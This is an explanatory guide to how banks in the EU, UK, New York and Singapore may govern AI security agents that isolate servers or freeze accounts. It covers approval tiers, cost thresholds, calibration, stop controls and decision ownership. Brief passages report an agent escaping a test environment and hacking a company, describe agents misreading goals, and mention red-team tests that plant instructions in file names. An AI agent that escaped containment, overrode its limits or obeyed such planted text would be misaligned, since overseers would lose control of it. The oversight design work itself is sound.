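Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Freezing a customer's account may well qualify. Isolating a server normally doesn't, even if it inconveniences thousands of customers, because the software hasn't made a decision about any of them individually.

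Suppose a fraud filter freezes a customer's current account on a Friday evening, and she cannot pay her rent or buy food with her card until Monday. Her bank needs to know whether a person was genuinely involved in the decision, how seriously it affected her, and whether the law permits it anyway.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they have the authority and competence to change it and consider all the relevant data. Freezes would still count as automated decisions if an employee simply clicked "confirm" on every one.

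In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a bank buys from a supplier and almost always follows, but this is an inference, because the case concerned credit.

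The GDPR doesn't specify in hours or euros how serious the effect must be. A blocked card payment that the customer can repeat after confirming it on her phone probably falls below the threshold, but a weekend without access to her money probably meets it, particularly if she has no other account. Whether an action meets the threshold can therefore depend on how long it lasts.

When Article 22 applies, the bank may still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the customer has explicitly consented. The purposes of such a law may include fraud prevention and the security of a service (Recital 71). EU payments law also lets a bank reserve the right in its contract to block a card on suspicion of fraud. That helps justify the block, but it doesn't settle whether blocking the card without human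 involvement was necessary.

A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22 must let the customer obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. All of this can happen after the freeze, so if an exception applies, Article 22 does not usually require a person to approve every freeze in advance. It does require somebody who can lift the freeze, and a bank whose customers can't reach anyone over the weekend will find it hard to show that its safeguards are effective. If no exception applies, a person must take a meaningful part in the decision before it takes effect.

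In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate package on data law. Firms should check the wording in force before relying on an older analysis.

#### The UK rules changed in 2025

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The main changes took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. When judging this, a firm must consider how far profiling produced the result.

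The larger change is that, for most personal data, a UK firm no longer has to fit a significant automated decision into one of the EU's three exceptions. It can use most of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data, provided that it tells the customer about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

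The 2025 Act created a new legal ground, "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing and detecting crime. A firm that relies on this ground, even partly, may not take a significant decision by automation alone. Fraud teams could easily miss this restriction because the ground seems to suit account freezes. A UK bank that wants its filter to freeze accounts without human involvement must choose another ground, such as its ordinary legitimate interests, and meet the conditions of that ground.

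These rules also protect employees. Suspending an employee without pay because of a risk score is almost certainly significant in either jurisdiction, but locking her out for an hour after a strange login is unlikely to be.

### New York's regulation and the American frameworks

Part 500 is the cyber security regulation of the New York State Department of Financial Services. It applies to banks, insurers and other firms that hold a licence or similar authorisation under the state's financial laws, with exemptions for small firms. It requires a response plan that defines roles and levels of decision-making authority, and controls that monitor authorised users' activity and detect when they misuse confidential information.

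Part 500 sets more specific duties for larger firms, which it calls Class A companies. They must run endpoint detection and response, along with central logging and security alerts, unless the chief information security officer approves in writing an equivalent or stronger control. A firm therefore needs a person's written approval to use something other than the standard tools, but Part 500 doesn't require approval each time those tools isolate a machine.

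The department's letter of 16 October 2024 on AI risks did not change this. It states that it imposes no new requirements, and it does not ban autonomous containment. It explains how firms should use Part 500 to address threats such as deepfakes and AI-assisted attacks, and encourages them to explore AI for their own defence, including for reviewing logs and alerts. Part 500 does require a risk assessment, however, and an examiner could ask how a firm's assessment covers an agent that can control the firm's servers.

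The US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, published on 19 February 2026, has even less force. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) describes it as "soft law" that creates no new legal obligations. But the law firm expects it to become a reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations, even if no regulator formally adopts it.

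The framework adapts a general one from the US Department of Commerce. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, the framework includes a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI and a matrix of 230 control objectives sorted by stage of adoption. A firm just starting with AI can apply fewer controls than one that uses it widely. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* links the material to a public-private partnership, the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group. The group's involvement helps explain why the framework reads as a management tool, but government backing alone does not make its control objectives legally binding.

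The same check applies to the AI framework that state supervisors published in 2026. A document that supervisors write together binds firms in a state only if that state gives it force, through a statute, a regulation or its supervisor's existing powers. For example, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state insurance supervisors, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, but the bulletin applies to insurers in a given state only when that state's supervisor issues it. A firm licensed in several states may therefore face different expectations for the same tool.

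### Singapore's guidelines and its framework for agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. MAS issues binding requirements in other forms, including notices.

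Firms have time to prepare because the guidelines are being phased in. Sections 3 and 4, on board oversight and systems for managing AI risk, take effect on 7 October 2027. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* places human oversight in the second phase, along with testing, cyber security and other controls over the life of a system. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* and The Business Times date that phase to 7 October 2028. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives 8 October 2028, so a compliance team should take its dates from the official document.

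Under the guidelines, controls should be proportionate to risk. The Straits Times reports that firms must keep an inventory of their AI that records its approved uses and who is accountable for it. When they assess risk, they must consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it performed badly. An agent that can isolate a payment server should rank high on both, while a tool that proofreads emails may need only a basic policy. Firms also remain accountable for AI that a supplier built or runs, and should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a service if they cannot bring its risk within their tolerance.

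A binding notice on technology risk limits unscheduled downtime at banks in Singapore to four hours in any 12 months for each critical system. A few mistaken isolations of a critical system could use up that allowance, whether or not a person approved them, so banks already have a reason to isolate systems carefully.

MAS and a group of firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. It covers what an AI agent may do, how the firm checks a proposed action before the agent takes it, and which records the firm keeps. Fintech News Singapore reports that it also covers when an action should trigger human review. This is closer to advance approval than anything in DORA.

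SAFR is a useful design document, but it is not legally binding. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) calls it an industry white paper. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) calls it an "Information Paper" and says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. The agents it typically describes make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit, so a security team would have to adapt it. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance the industry needs for agents.

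### The rules applied to three tools

The table applies to a bank that uses AI-based tools and operates in the EU, the UK, New York and Singapore. Separate rules on incident reporting, personal accountability and model risk may also apply.

| Rule and force | Server isolation | Customer account freeze | Employee monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (binding) | Automatic isolation allowed. If it counts as a change, approval may follow. | No approval duty for each freeze. Security and testing duties apply to the system. | Firms must monitor user activity. No approval duty for each alert. |
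| AI Act (binding; Annex III duties from 2 December 2027) | Probably not high-risk if solely for cyber security. | Fraud detection is outside the credit entry. Use in lending may bring it back in. | Probably high-risk if it evaluates individuals' behaviour. People must then be able to override and stop it. |
| GDPR Article 22 (binding) | Normally does not apply, because there is no decision about an individual. | Applies to a significant freeze without meaningful human involvement. Needs an exception and safeguards. | Applies if a score alone leads to suspension or another serious result. |
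| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D (binding) | Normally do not apply. | More legal grounds than in the EU, but human intervention must be available. "Recognised legitimate interests" cannot support full automation. | Same test and safeguards for significant decisions about staff. |
| New York Part 500 (binding) | Larger firms need endpoint detection or an approved equivalent. No approval duty for each isolation. | No general approval duty. Federal law separately requires an investigation when a customer reports an error. | Firms must monitor authorised users. No approval duty for each alert. |
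| New York's October 2024 letter (guidance) | Encourages defensive AI and adds no duty. | Adds no duty. | Adds no duty. |
| Treasury framework (voluntary) | Control objectives a firm may adopt. | Same. | Same. |
| State supervisors' framework (no force by itself) | Check whether the state has given it force. | Same. | Same. |
| MAS guidelines (supervisory expectations, in phases from 7 October 2027) | Human oversight in proportion to the agent's autonomy and possible harm, by 7 October 2028. | Same, with closer scrutiny where customers could suffer serious harm. | Same, in proportion to the effect on staff. |
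| SAFR (voluntary) | Can be adapted to decide when an agent must ask. | Closer to its financial examples, but still optional. | Little direct relevance unless an agent acts on the alerts. |

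## Deciding which actions may run without approval

The law mostly lets the firm decide which actions may run without approval, so the firm needs a method that it can apply to every action and defend afterwards. It can start by sorting the actions by how much damage a mistake would do. It then has to decide how likely an attack must be before the software acts without approval, and set limits in case the software misjudges that likelihood.

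### Sorting the actions

The firm begins by listing everything the software can do. The accounts and permissions the software holds are a better guide than the supplier's brochure, because an agent may use any of them. The list should cover effects as well as commands. For example, an agent with no command to isolate the payment server could still cut it off if it can change the firewall to block the server's address. One command may need several entries, such as one for isolating laptops and another for servers.

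Staff then rate each entry on four points:

- **Reversibility.** Reconnecting a server may take seconds, but staff may then spend hours tracing payments that failed halfway.
- **Reach.** This is the number of systems or customers that a mistake would affect.
- **Importance of the service.** The security team can't judge this alone. A server with an obscure name may turn out to authorise every card payment.
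- **Harm from delay.** This is what an intruder could do while a request waits for an answer.

Finally, the firm assigns each entry to one of four tiers. In the automatic tier, the software acts and keeps a log. In the action-with-notice tier, it acts and immediately alerts a person who can reverse the action (a human on the loop). In the prior-approval tier, it acts only after a person approves (a human in the loop). In the prohibited tier, the software cannot take the action, and staff who need it must carry it out themselves with other tools.

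A bank's list might include these entries:

| Action | If it is a mistake | Harm from delay | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Almost none | Low | Automatic |
| Move a suspicious email out of inboxes | Staff can restore it in seconds | Medium | Automatic |
| Isolate a staff laptop | One person loses a morning | High | Notice |
| Disable an administrator's account | Urgent repairs may stop | High | Prior approval |
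| Isolate the payment server | Card payments stop | High | Prior approval |
| Wipe a server | Data may be lost for good | Low once the server is isolated | Prohibited |
| Change its own permissions or delete its own logs | Staff lose control of the agent | None | Prohibited |

Averaging the four ratings would be a mistake. Isolating the payment server is easy to reverse and affects only one machine, but the service is important enough to justify prior approval. Harm from delay is the only rating that favours less approval, and for the payment server it conflicts with the others.

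### The threshold for acting without waiting

A short calculation helps when both delay and error are expensive. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, L the loss that the bank avoids by acting now, and C the cost of acting wrongly. If the software waits, the bank loses L whenever the attack is real, so waiting costs p × L on average. If the software acts, the bank loses C whenever the alert is false, which costs (1 − p) × C on average. Acting without waiting is cheaper when

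p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

The table applies this to two machines, with invented costs.

| | Staff laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful action, C | £200 | £500,000 |
| Loss avoided by acting now, L | £20,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Threshold, C / (C + L) | about 1% | 20% |

The software should isolate the laptop even if 95 out of 100 such alerts are false. It should isolate the server only if at least one alert in five is real. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two costs, so doubling both would not change it.

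L is easy to overstate. Isolating the server stops card payments whether or not an intruder is there, so the bank has to subtract the cost of that interruption from the loss it avoids. L also excludes any damage that a person could prevent by answering later. Suppose an analyst can reliably determine within five minutes whether there is an intruder, and an intruder could do £50,000 of extra damage in that time. L is then only £50,000, and the threshold rises to 500,000 / 550,000, or 91%. If nobody will look until morning, L may be the full £2 million. A bank that pays for a quick reviewer therefore has much less reason to let the software isolate the server without approval.

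### Why 60% confidence was not enough

In the invented case, the agent asked to isolate the payment server with a stated confidence of 60%. If that figure is accurate, the agent was right to act, because waiting costs £1,200,000 on average (0.6 × £2,000,000) and acting costs £200,000 (0.4 × £500,000).

Suppose instead that only 9% of such alerts are real, as in the earlier base-rate example. Waiting then costs £180,000 on average and acting costs £455,000, so the agent should have waited. The bank's error was to treat the agent's stated confidence of 60% as a probability without checking it. If that figure had been accurate, isolating the server would have been the right policy, even though four in ten isolations would have hit a healthy server. The fact that a backup job caused this alert therefore doesn't show by itself that the policy was wrong.

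A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. For example, about 60% of the alerts that a calibrated agent scores at 60% are real attacks. An AI agent's scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. When a language model states its confidence, it may be generating a plausible number that isn't based on a count of past cases.

To check calibration, the bank groups past alerts by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were real. Its history might look like this:

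| Stated confidence | Past alerts | Real attacks | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| 70% to 90% | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Over 90% | 40 | 34 | 85% |

The bank should use the last column as p. On this history, alerts with a stated 60% fall below the server's 20% threshold, while those with a stated 80% exceed it. These estimates are less certain when a group contains few alerts. With 18 real attacks in 200 alerts, the true share probably lies between about 6% and 14%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that it is below the threshold. If the bank had only ten such alerts, one of them real, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and the bank couldn't tell whether it was above or below the threshold.

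The counts are only as reliable as the investigations behind them. If staff rebuild every isolated laptop without looking for an intruder, nobody learns which alerts were false. The overall share can also hide differences between machines, because alerts about servers with nightly backups may be false far more often than alerts about laptops. Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. If 9% of a bank's flags are real, a tool that gives every flag a score of 9% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish an attack from a backup.

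### Where the formula fails

The bank may not know the costs. C includes customers stranded without a working card, which is hard to price, and L depends on what a particular intruder wants. If the bank can only estimate L as between £500,000 and £10 million, the server's threshold could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%, and a 9% chance of attack could justify either choice. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which estimate the bank needs to improve, but a person should make the decision until that estimate is better.

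The formula also works poorly for rare disasters. It gives the same value to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £2 billion as to a certain loss of £2 million. If the larger loss would bankrupt a bank, the bank cannot treat the two as equal. It will also have little or no history from which to estimate the probability of such a loss. The risk of disaster can be a reason to act immediately or to wait for approval, since an intruder in the payment system and a mistaken shutdown of every server could both threaten the bank.

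The estimate of C becomes unreliable when many actions run at once. Isolating one laptop costs £200, but isolating 3,000 at once may close the call centre and cost far more than 3,000 × £200. A bank with two payment servers may lose one without customers noticing, but losing both stops the service. Errors tend to happen together because the same faulty rule or update runs everywhere, as CrowdStrike's customers found in 2024.

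The formula also compares only two options, but the bank often has others. An intruder copying data out of the payment server needs an outside connection. Suppose blocking that connection would prevent £1.5 million of losses if the attack is real and cost £5,000 if it is not. The threshold for blocking is then about 0.3%, so even at a 9% chance of attack the agent should block the connection immediately and ask a person about any further action.

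### When the agent must ask, whatever its confidence

A firm can rely less on uncertain scores by listing conditions that always require approval. The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) final AI guidance for financial firms, published on 15 October 2026, recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the intensity of oversight should reflect the importance and risk of each use, along with the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

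The 10 June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) listed 12 practices that firms could choose from. Its steps for agents included defining which actions are prohibited and which need approval at set checkpoints, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope. For agents that move money, the steps included approval or dual authorisation, in which two people must agree, above a certain value.

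The final version is firmer. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB said it strengthened its recommendations on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents in a way that "treats them as synthetic employees". The final text instead asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent told to stop data leaving the bank might do so by halting card payments, which a new employee would know not to do. The final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*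 (2026), also notes that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Because the supplier may also replace the underlying model at short notice, a probation period is weaker evidence about an agent than about an employee.

Some controls designed for staff are still useful for AI agents, such as giving each agent its own identity so that the firm can trace and limit what it does. But it is risky to assume that an agent will use common sense in situations its instructions don't cover.

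The recommendation leaves firms to choose the triggers. For a bank's security agent, they might be:

- the target supports card payments or another service that customers rely on;
- the action would affect more than 20 machines within an hour;
- the next step needs a tool or data that the original task did not require;
- the evidence consists mainly of text that an outsider could have written.

The June draft also listed a low confidence score as an example of when a person should step in. This trigger works only if the scores are calibrated, because an overconfident agent will seldom report low confidence, even when it is wrong.

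### Building the limits into the surrounding software

The software around the agent has to enforce these triggers. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 September, calls this layer a harness, meaning the tools, workflows, controls, data and operating environments around a model. The article summarises discussions in a forum where firms share information about frontier AI, and states that it sets no supervisory expectations and gives no guidance.

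The article's main argument is that access to a powerful model does not by itself give a firm a working cyber defence. The harness determines what information the model receives, what tasks it performs and how its output reaches staff. Firms can build controls into the harness, including approval workflows, isolated networks, monitoring and rules of engagement. The model's own safeguards are then only one part of the protection.

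Most of the article concerns AI that searches for flaws in a firm's software. Firms can often keep that AI away from live systems. Forum participants generally considered it riskier to deploy AI directly in production networks (the live systems that serve customers). A containment agent can't avoid that risk because it has to isolate machines on the live network to stop an attack, so the limits on its actions have to work there.

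The article also compares harnesses built by suppliers with those built in-house. A supplier's harness may fit its model closely but offer little visibility into how it works, while an in-house one needs more engineering and maintenance. A bank that buys a harness should therefore find out whether it can inspect and change the approval step. Some firms add a layer that lets them swap models. This reduces dependence on a supplier, but the bank needs to repeat its calibration check after each swap.

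#### Narrow permissions

The FSB's June draft applies the principle of least privilege to agents and any sub-agents they start, giving each only the access its task requires. For the payment server, the security agent could be allowed to read logs but not to isolate the machine. An approval would then grant permission for that one command, for perhaps ten minutes. Without approval, the command fails even if the agent has concluded that the machine should be isolated.

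#### Caps on actions

Capping the number of actions an agent can take in a period, such as ten laptop isolations an hour, limits the damage from simultaneous errors. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, considers similar limits for agents that control money. The regulations it discusses include caps on the volume or value of an agent's transactions, escalation of unusual activity, and powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

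Capping the number of actions a security agent may take without approval can also cause harm. The bank bought the agent for emergencies such as malware spreading to 500 laptops in an hour, and a cap of ten would stop the defence almost immediately. When the agent reaches the cap, it should therefore send an urgent request to the person on duty, who needs the authority to raise the cap.

#### Tested rollback

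Rollback means undoing an action and restoring the service. Staff should test it on real equipment and measure the time until customers can pay again, which may be much longer than the reconnect command takes to finish. Tests can also reveal dependencies that hinder rollback. For example, the isolated server may no longer accept the reconnect command, or the agent may have disabled the account of the engineer who knows how to reconnect it.

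Faster rollback can change whether isolation is justified. If the payment server's outage costs £500,000 over 75 minutes, and the cost rises evenly with time, a 15-minute outage costs £100,000. The threshold for isolating the server then drops from 20% to about 5%, so a 9% chance of attack is enough. But the outage will be that short only if somebody discovers the mistake within those 15 minutes, which is unlikely if nobody is answering requests.

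#### A stop control

Staff also need a way to halt the agent that the agent cannot block or alter. The stop control should run on separate equipment, under accounts the agent cannot access. It should cancel the agent's permissions, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent obeys it. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

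The FSB's June draft describes controls for stopping an agent that range from complete shutdown to a gradual handover from autonomous to human operation. A bank might first stop the agent from isolating machines but still let it search logs. The bank also needs a replacement defence, such as the older playbooks, or staff may hesitate to use the stop control during an attack. Staff also need to know which of the agent's actions are still in force, because halting the agent doesn't reconnect the machines it has isolated.

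### Timeout rules

In the invented case, the timeout rule turned prior approval into automatic action with a five-minute delay. An unanswered request is not evidence of an attack, so unless the agent received new information in between, the alert was as likely to be real at 02:15 as at 02:10.

Such a rule also helps attackers who want to trick the agent into disconnecting the server, because they can strike at night or keep analysts busy with false alerts.

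Each action therefore needs its own timeout rule, including actions with notice, where nobody may acknowledge the notice.

| Action | Wait | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a staff laptop (with notice) | 15 minutes | Keep it isolated and call the next person on the rota |
| Disable an administrator's account | 5 minutes | End the current sessions, require a new login and call the next person |
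| Isolate the payment server | 5 minutes | Block the suspicious connection, leave the server running and call the next person |

The threshold formula can help staff choose the default, provided they update the costs as the wait grows. An intruder with all night may do far more than £2 million of damage. If L reaches £8 million by 06:00, the server's threshold falls to about 6%, and isolation is worthwhile even at a 9% chance of attack. C changes too, because stopping card payments on a Saturday afternoon affects many more shoppers than stopping them before dawn. A bank could write separate rules for different hours, but staff have to be able to remember and test them.

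Taking no action until someone answers an approval request is a safe default only if someone eventually does. A bank that chooses this default for its payment server accepts that a real attack may continue until then, so it has to treat the backup staff rota as part of the control.

### Trial running without power to act

Before giving an agent any authority, the firm can run it on live alerts with its commands disabled. Engineers often call this shadow deployment. The agent reads the same logs as the analysts and records what it would have done, while the analysts work without seeing its proposals. Staff then compare each proposal with what the analysts found.

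Suppose that in three months the agent proposes 400 laptop isolations, and 40 of them involve real attacks. That 10% share is well above the 1% threshold for laptops. At the costs used earlier, the 360 mistakes would have cost £72,000, and acting on the 40 attacks would have avoided up to £800,000 in losses. The case for isolating laptops automatically is strong, unless many of the mistakes would have happened at the same time.

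In the same period, the agent might propose isolating a payment server three times, each time wrongly. Three cases are too few to establish how often the agent is wrong, but they give the bank no reason to allow automatic isolation. Serious attacks on important servers are rare, so a bank may never collect enough evidence about these actions from ordinary operation.

Staged attacks can fill part of the gap. The FSB's June draft recommends red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses, and suggests trying to make an agent act outside its limits. For a security agent, testers could plant instructions in a file name or run a backup that resembles data theft. They should also test how the agent interacts with other agents, since one agent might isolate a server while another isolates its backup server.

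Even a careful trial cannot show what happens after an action. When a server is isolated, it stops sending some logs and other systems report errors, and the agent may treat these as further signs of attack. The next stage should therefore give the agent limited authority to act, for example on 50 laptops in the IT department, with a low cap and an analyst watching.

### Widening and withdrawing authority

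The firm should decide what evidence it will accept before it sees the results, because a team that has spent months on an agent will be tempted to excuse its errors. To move an action to a less restrictive tier, a bank might require that:

- the share of real attacks exceeds the threshold even at the low end of its statistical range;
- staff have restored the service within the planned time in every recent rollback test;
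- the stop control has worked under realistic load;
- testers have failed to make the agent exceed its permissions.

Firms should extend the system's authority to act without approval one action at a time. A good record on laptops is weak evidence of how it will perform on servers, where both the alerts and the consequences of a mistake are different.

An action should immediately require prior approval again, pending a new trial, after events such as a change of model, a new tool, rewritten instructions, a failed test of the stop control, or a wrongful action against an important service. The FSB's June draft similarly suggests defining triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on performance measures or user requests. Where tests give poor results, it suggests more intensive oversight or limiting the system to lower-risk uses until the concern has passed.

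Withdrawing an agent's powers can also do harm. If a supplier's update automatically suspends all of them, the response to real attacks on laptops will have to wait for a person, and the formula showed that delay is very harmful there. A bank can avoid much of this delay by testing the update while the old version keeps working. If the supplier replaces the model without keeping the old one available, the bank needs playbooks ready to take over.

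### SENTINEL-RL, a published tiered design

Few published designs address these limits thoroughly. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that researchers had built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes a system with three tiers. In the first, the software gathers information automatically. In the second, it carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, once a separate AI "critic" has checked the evidence. In the third, a person must approve actions the paper classes as high-stakes and irreversible, including disconnecting a machine. This is stricter than the bank's list above, which lets software isolate laptops.

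The design includes several of the limits already described. Each proposed action comes with a script to undo it, and the system tests containment actions on a simulated copy of the network before running them on real machines. A stop control can reduce the system to basic rule-based logging in under a minute.

SENTINEL-RL also restricts the language model, which only explains the result to the analyst and checks that the evidence supports it. An alert starts when one machine makes more than 25 login attempts within ten seconds. A neural network summarises the connections around that machine, and a separate program, trained by trial and error, chooses one of four kinds of lookup or delivers a verdict. The program must have evidence from at least two sources before it delivers a verdict.

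Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested the verdicts on records from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The records cover 58 days of real network activity, including authorised attacks, and the team kept the last eight days for testing. Of the events the system classed as attacks, 91% were real attacks (precision), and it found 87% of the labelled attack events (recall). In a separate timing test, the system took a median of 6.3 seconds to get from the first warning to a finished explanation on the analyst's screen.

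These results support the detection method more than the tiers. The evaluation covers data loading, alert speed, verdict accuracy and total response time, but does not test the approval rules, the undo scripts, the simulated network or the stop control. The paper describes the confidence score as calibrated but reports no calibration test. The abstract presents the 6.3 seconds as including human approval, but the timing breakdown ends when the explanation is ready, before anyone has read it.

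The paper is also inconsistent about which actions need a person's approval. One passage allows reversible containment to proceed after the critic's check, but others require a person to approve any change to the infrastructure. A bank copying the design would first have to decide which rule to follow, since that determines whether the second tier is automatic.

The 91% precision may not carry over to a bank, because precision depends on how common attacks are in the data. If attacks were 100 times rarer among the bank's events and error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 9%. That would still be enough for the laptop in the example, but not for the payment server. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say they set the login limit so that predictable bursts from automated batch jobs would not trigger it. They do not report how often such jobs triggered it anyway, the figure the bank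 with the backup job would most need.

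## Naming and recording the owner of an automated decision

A list of tiers shows what a firm's software may do without human approval, but an examiner will also want to know who agreed to those permissions. The decision owner is the named person who answers for a class of automated decisions, including those no one reviewed. Firms can easily name the wrong person because several people have some claim to own a security tool, and each controls a different part of it.

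### Six roles that firms confuse

At a bank, the roles might look like this:

| Role | Typical holder | What the holder controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tool owner | Head of security engineering | Whether the agent runs, which accounts it uses and which commands it can give |
| Model owner | Head of detection | How the agent scores alerts, how staff test the scores, and when a new version goes live |
| Service owner | Head of card payments | How the service runs, and what the bank does when it stops |
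| Approver | On-call analyst | The answer to one request |
| Accountable executive | Chief operating officer | Security budgets, staffing and appointments |
| Board | Directors | How much risk and disruption the bank will accept overall |

The tool owner and the model owner are easy to confuse because one product usually contains both the tool and the model. If the agent isolates a server that it should not have had permission to isolate, the tool owner has to explain why. If the agent gives alerts about backup jobs a 60% chance of being real when only 9% are, the model owner has to explain the error. When a bank buys the whole product, the supplier does much of the work on the model, but a bank employee still has to check the scores against the bank's own alerts.

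Security teams tend to forget the service owner, such as the head of card payments, who takes the complaints when payments stop. The head of security takes the complaints when an intruder gets in. Deciding alone, the head of card payments would probably never isolate a payment server, and the head of security would do it too readily. Isolation therefore needs the service owner's consent, and if the two can't agree, an executive senior to both has to decide.

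The executive and the board are accountable for the arrangements as a whole. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA expects a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. The board sets the strategy and risk appetite and needs regular figures to monitor the results, but it doesn't own each decision to isolate a system. If a firm can name only the board as the approver of an isolation, probably nobody looked closely at the payment server.

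In a small brokerage, one person may hold four of these roles. That can work, provided the firm records the arrangement and someone else challenges that person's decisions.

### Why the owner is the person who granted the authority

The decision owner should be whoever granted the software standing authority to act. Suppose the head of security operations lets software isolate staff laptops, and over the next year it isolates 400 without anyone considering any of them beforehand. She is the only person who weighed the benefits of isolating laptops against the mistakes. She could have refused, set a higher threshold or asked for a longer trial, and she can still withdraw the permission.

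According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* (2026), at the upper end of the Mills Review's scale of autonomy, people mainly set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee outcomes. Responsibility for an automated decision therefore has to attach to the permission that allowed it.

A timeout rule that lets an agent proceed when nobody answers is also a standing authority, even if the firm records it as a technical setting. In the invented bank case, whoever approved the five-minute rule gave the agent permission to isolate a payment server without human approval.

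The analyst shouldn't be the only person named. Naming only him would be convenient because he was on the rota and the request went to his phone, but he didn't choose the threshold, the five minutes or the number of people on duty. He couldn't change the agent's permissions, and he may not have known what would happen if he didn't respond. In a 2019 paper, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The accidents she studied include the loss of Air France flight 447.

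Blaming the analyst also leaves the fault in the rule uncorrected. The bank can discipline him and put a colleague on the rota, but the rule will produce the same result the next time a request goes unanswered. The analyst is still responsible for his own duties. If he had agreed to be reachable and switched off his phone, the bank can take that up with him, but that doesn't make him responsible for the rule.

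The head of security operations answers for her decision to act on the model owner's evidence. One could reasonably object that she may not understand the model well enough to answer for it, and she does depend on the model owner, who answers for any evidence that was false or careless. But if she couldn't tell whether the agent's 60% was a measured rate or a guess, she had good reason not to sign.

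An automated decision can also lose its owner without anyone noticing. If the person who allowed the software to isolate laptops leaves the bank, the software keeps isolating them under her permission. A successor should have to sign the permission again within a few weeks, and it should end if nobody does. Committees cause a similar problem, because minutes that record "the committee approved the proposal" don't name anyone who has to watch the results. A committee can advise on a proposal or refuse it, but one member should sign any approval.

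### What the law asks of named people

The UK, the EU and New York each place legal duties on people near the top of a firm, but in different ways. The head of security operations will often rank below all of these people. The firm itself therefore has to link the person who signed a particular rule to the person who answers to the authorities.

#### The UK's regime for individuals

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other firms that the FCA regulates. Firms authorised only for payment services or electronic money have so far been outside it. People in the most senior roles need a regulator's approval, and each has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they are responsible for managing. Firms must also allocate "prescribed responsibilities" to senior managers. The Bank of England notes that, for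 banks, one of these is compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules.

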